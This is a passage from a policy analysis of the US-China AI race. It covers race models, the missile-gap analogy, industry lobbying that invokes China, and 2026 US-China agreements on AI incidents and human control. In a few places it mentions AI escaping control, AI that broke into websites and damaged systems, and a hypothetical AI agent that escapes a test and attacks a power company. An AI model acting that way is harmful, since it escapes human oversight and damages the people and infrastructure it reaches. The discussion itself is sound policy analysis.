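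Brundage fears that armies will take the same shortcuts. Like Paul Scharre, he worries that automated forces could escalate a conflict faster than people could stop it, and he thinks even a telephone hotline between leaders might be too slow.

The two writers disagree partly because they expect AGI at very different times. Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Amodei's report in September 2026 that AI was helping to build its successors fits Brundage's forecast better, though it doesn't prove the forecast right. If Brundage is right, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway, and governments have little to gain by shortening it.

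Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster however quickly AGI comes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Their plan includes making AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Much of this would still be useful if China got ahead.

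### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

If enmity makes a race more dangerous, how officials describe a rival may matter too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said, "Nothing would matter if China pulled away on AI", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. That is close to e = 1 in the first model, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The same article quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, as saying that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao doesn't speak for his government, but his remark fits the idea that each side's fear of the other's dominance is feeding the race.

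In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that didn't exist, and the United States raced to close it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about how fast his factories produced missiles. The United States went on to build about 1,000 land-based missiles in the 1960s. The Soviet Union passed that number by about 1970, so Americans then faced the large Soviet arsenal they had wrongly believed existed a decade earlier.

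The order of events doesn't prove that the false alarm caused the Soviet build-up. Moscow had other reasons to build, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, and might have done so whatever Americans believed. The episode is stronger evidence that correcting a mistake doesn't undo its effects, because Kennedy's officials learned early on that the gap wasn't real, yet most of the missiles came later.

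In a 2018 survey experiment, published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how arguments about an AI race affect the views of the American public. They told 2,000 American adults that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They then randomly assigned each person to read an article in favour of staying ahead of China, an article about the risk of a catastrophic war, an article about using AI for the good of all people, or, in the control group, no article. Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

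The answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. People who had read about the risk of war agreed more strongly with cooperating than with investing, which suggests that opinions depend partly on which danger people have just heard about. But even the control group heard that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of the word "race" by itself. A better test would describe the same spending to all respondents but call it a race for only half of them. Officials who follow China every day might also be much harder to sway than the public.

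### Who gains from the race argument

Transformer traces how companies have used the threat from China since 2017. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators questioning him after a scandal over Facebook users' data that restricting uses such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that brought new technology into its military fastest would win. His company, Scale AI, had a $249 million Pentagon deal from 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

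Opponents of AI regulation later used the argument about China. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though not necessarily because of that argument. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that would help China. Samm Sacks, the researcher at New America, called this method an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

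People who want stricter policies also have interests. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Supporters of chip controls included researchers at RAND and at a Georgetown University centre, both of which received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes. The foundation has also supported both the RAND work behind Abraham's model and the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. Its article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so the article's conclusions and Ó hÉigeartaigh's are not independent.

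In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, grouping statements by theme. One theme, which she calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. For example, a chief executive warned senators against adopting China's style of regulation, and an Nvidia executive urged them to preserve the American lead. Senators used similar language. Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and he wanted AI that strengthened open societies.

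Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but she also says that 21 people testified, so the exact share is unclear. Her study shows that senators and executives talked about China in similar ways, but not that the senators got their views from the executives. Coons, for example, could have formed his view from intelligence briefings or news reports.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dropping safety rules would not work even if the race were real. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites the gap in test results between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen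 months.

His case is weaker when he argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. He gives the example of environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But carmakers had years to adapt, and a rule that delayed every new American AI model by six months could use up most of the present lead. The effect on the lead depends on the rule. A safety test that took three weeks would use up about an eighth of a six-month lead, and it might prevent an accident that would set the whole industry back much further.

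Wang's company profited from military contracts, but the Chinese armed forces really were buying AI, as their own procurement records show. Even so, the threat a company describes has to justify the policy it wants. China's purchases of military AI are a good reason to buy better defences, but a poor reason to let an American company release an untested model.

### How Washington answered the calls to slow down

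In September 2026 Amodei asked for a slower pace and several of his competitors agreed, so the government could no longer say that only outsiders wanted one. The government mostly rejected the idea. President Trump called opposition to AI and new data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that China would benefit from American restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that staying ahead in AI was probably among the most important things the country could do, militarily and economically, and that it must not lose this race. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* reports Meink's comments and adds that Trump considers the fears unfounded because he believes AI will stay under human control.

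In the RAND model's terms, Trump thinks the shared cost of accelerating is small. If he is right, racing makes sense for the United States whatever China does. Amodei and Trump both want to stay ahead of China, but they disagree most about how likely AI is to escape control. The companies that build AI know much more about that than the president does, although they have no special knowledge of China.

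Few of the critics had proposed the "unilateral disarmament" that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called "the wrong approach" on 23 September. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down by no more than the length of their lead. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI development, had called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international agreement.

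Stanley also reported that up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 people in the department who had used AI before. Many supporters of racing say such fast adoption matters most. But those people could still have used the current models if new ones had been coming out more slowly, so the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly without wanting companies to hurry the next generation.

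Some in Congress drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Senator Richard Blumenthal said AI that broke into websites and damaged systems was as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for immediate new legislation, with reviews of AI systems and a larger role for human judgement.

The administration did accept some precautions. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which nobody could enforce in court, under which the companies would police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord suggests that the White House did not see every safeguard as helping China. But in both race models, a company has to worry that its competitors may cut corners even if it doesn't, and a promise that anyone can break does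 little to reassure it.

### Talking to China while competing

Days earlier, Trump had agreed with Xi to start regular talks on AI's risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also planned a channel for reporting incidents. Although the dialogue's name refers to "superintelligence," Trump's officials use that term for AI in general.

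Bessent said in New York in November that the dialogue would let each country warn the other quickly about a serious AI incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes him as saying that the two countries also expected to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of the technology. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that he wanted to combine competition with responsible leadership. He has also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause".

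Those two positions are compatible. A warning channel makes some accidents less dangerous without slowing either country down. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. In the RAND model, this reduces the harm that accelerating does to both countries, which is good in itself but also makes accelerating slightly more attractive. Sharing ways to test models might do more to encourage restraint, because it could help the governments agree on how large the dangers are. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND study, models the race with risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

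On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described is much broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which was that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

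Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, or how it would know if the other violated the understanding. An American officer watching a Chinese missile in flight can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The understanding may still influence what each military buys, especially if commanders would rather not leave such decisions to a program.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The agreements are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown, since it gave up very little, but they count against the claim that the two countries can't cooperate on AI while they compete. The incident channel could be a first real test of trust if one of China's AI systems causes serious damage abroad, because Beijing would have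 to decide whether to admit it to Washington before American investigators find out.
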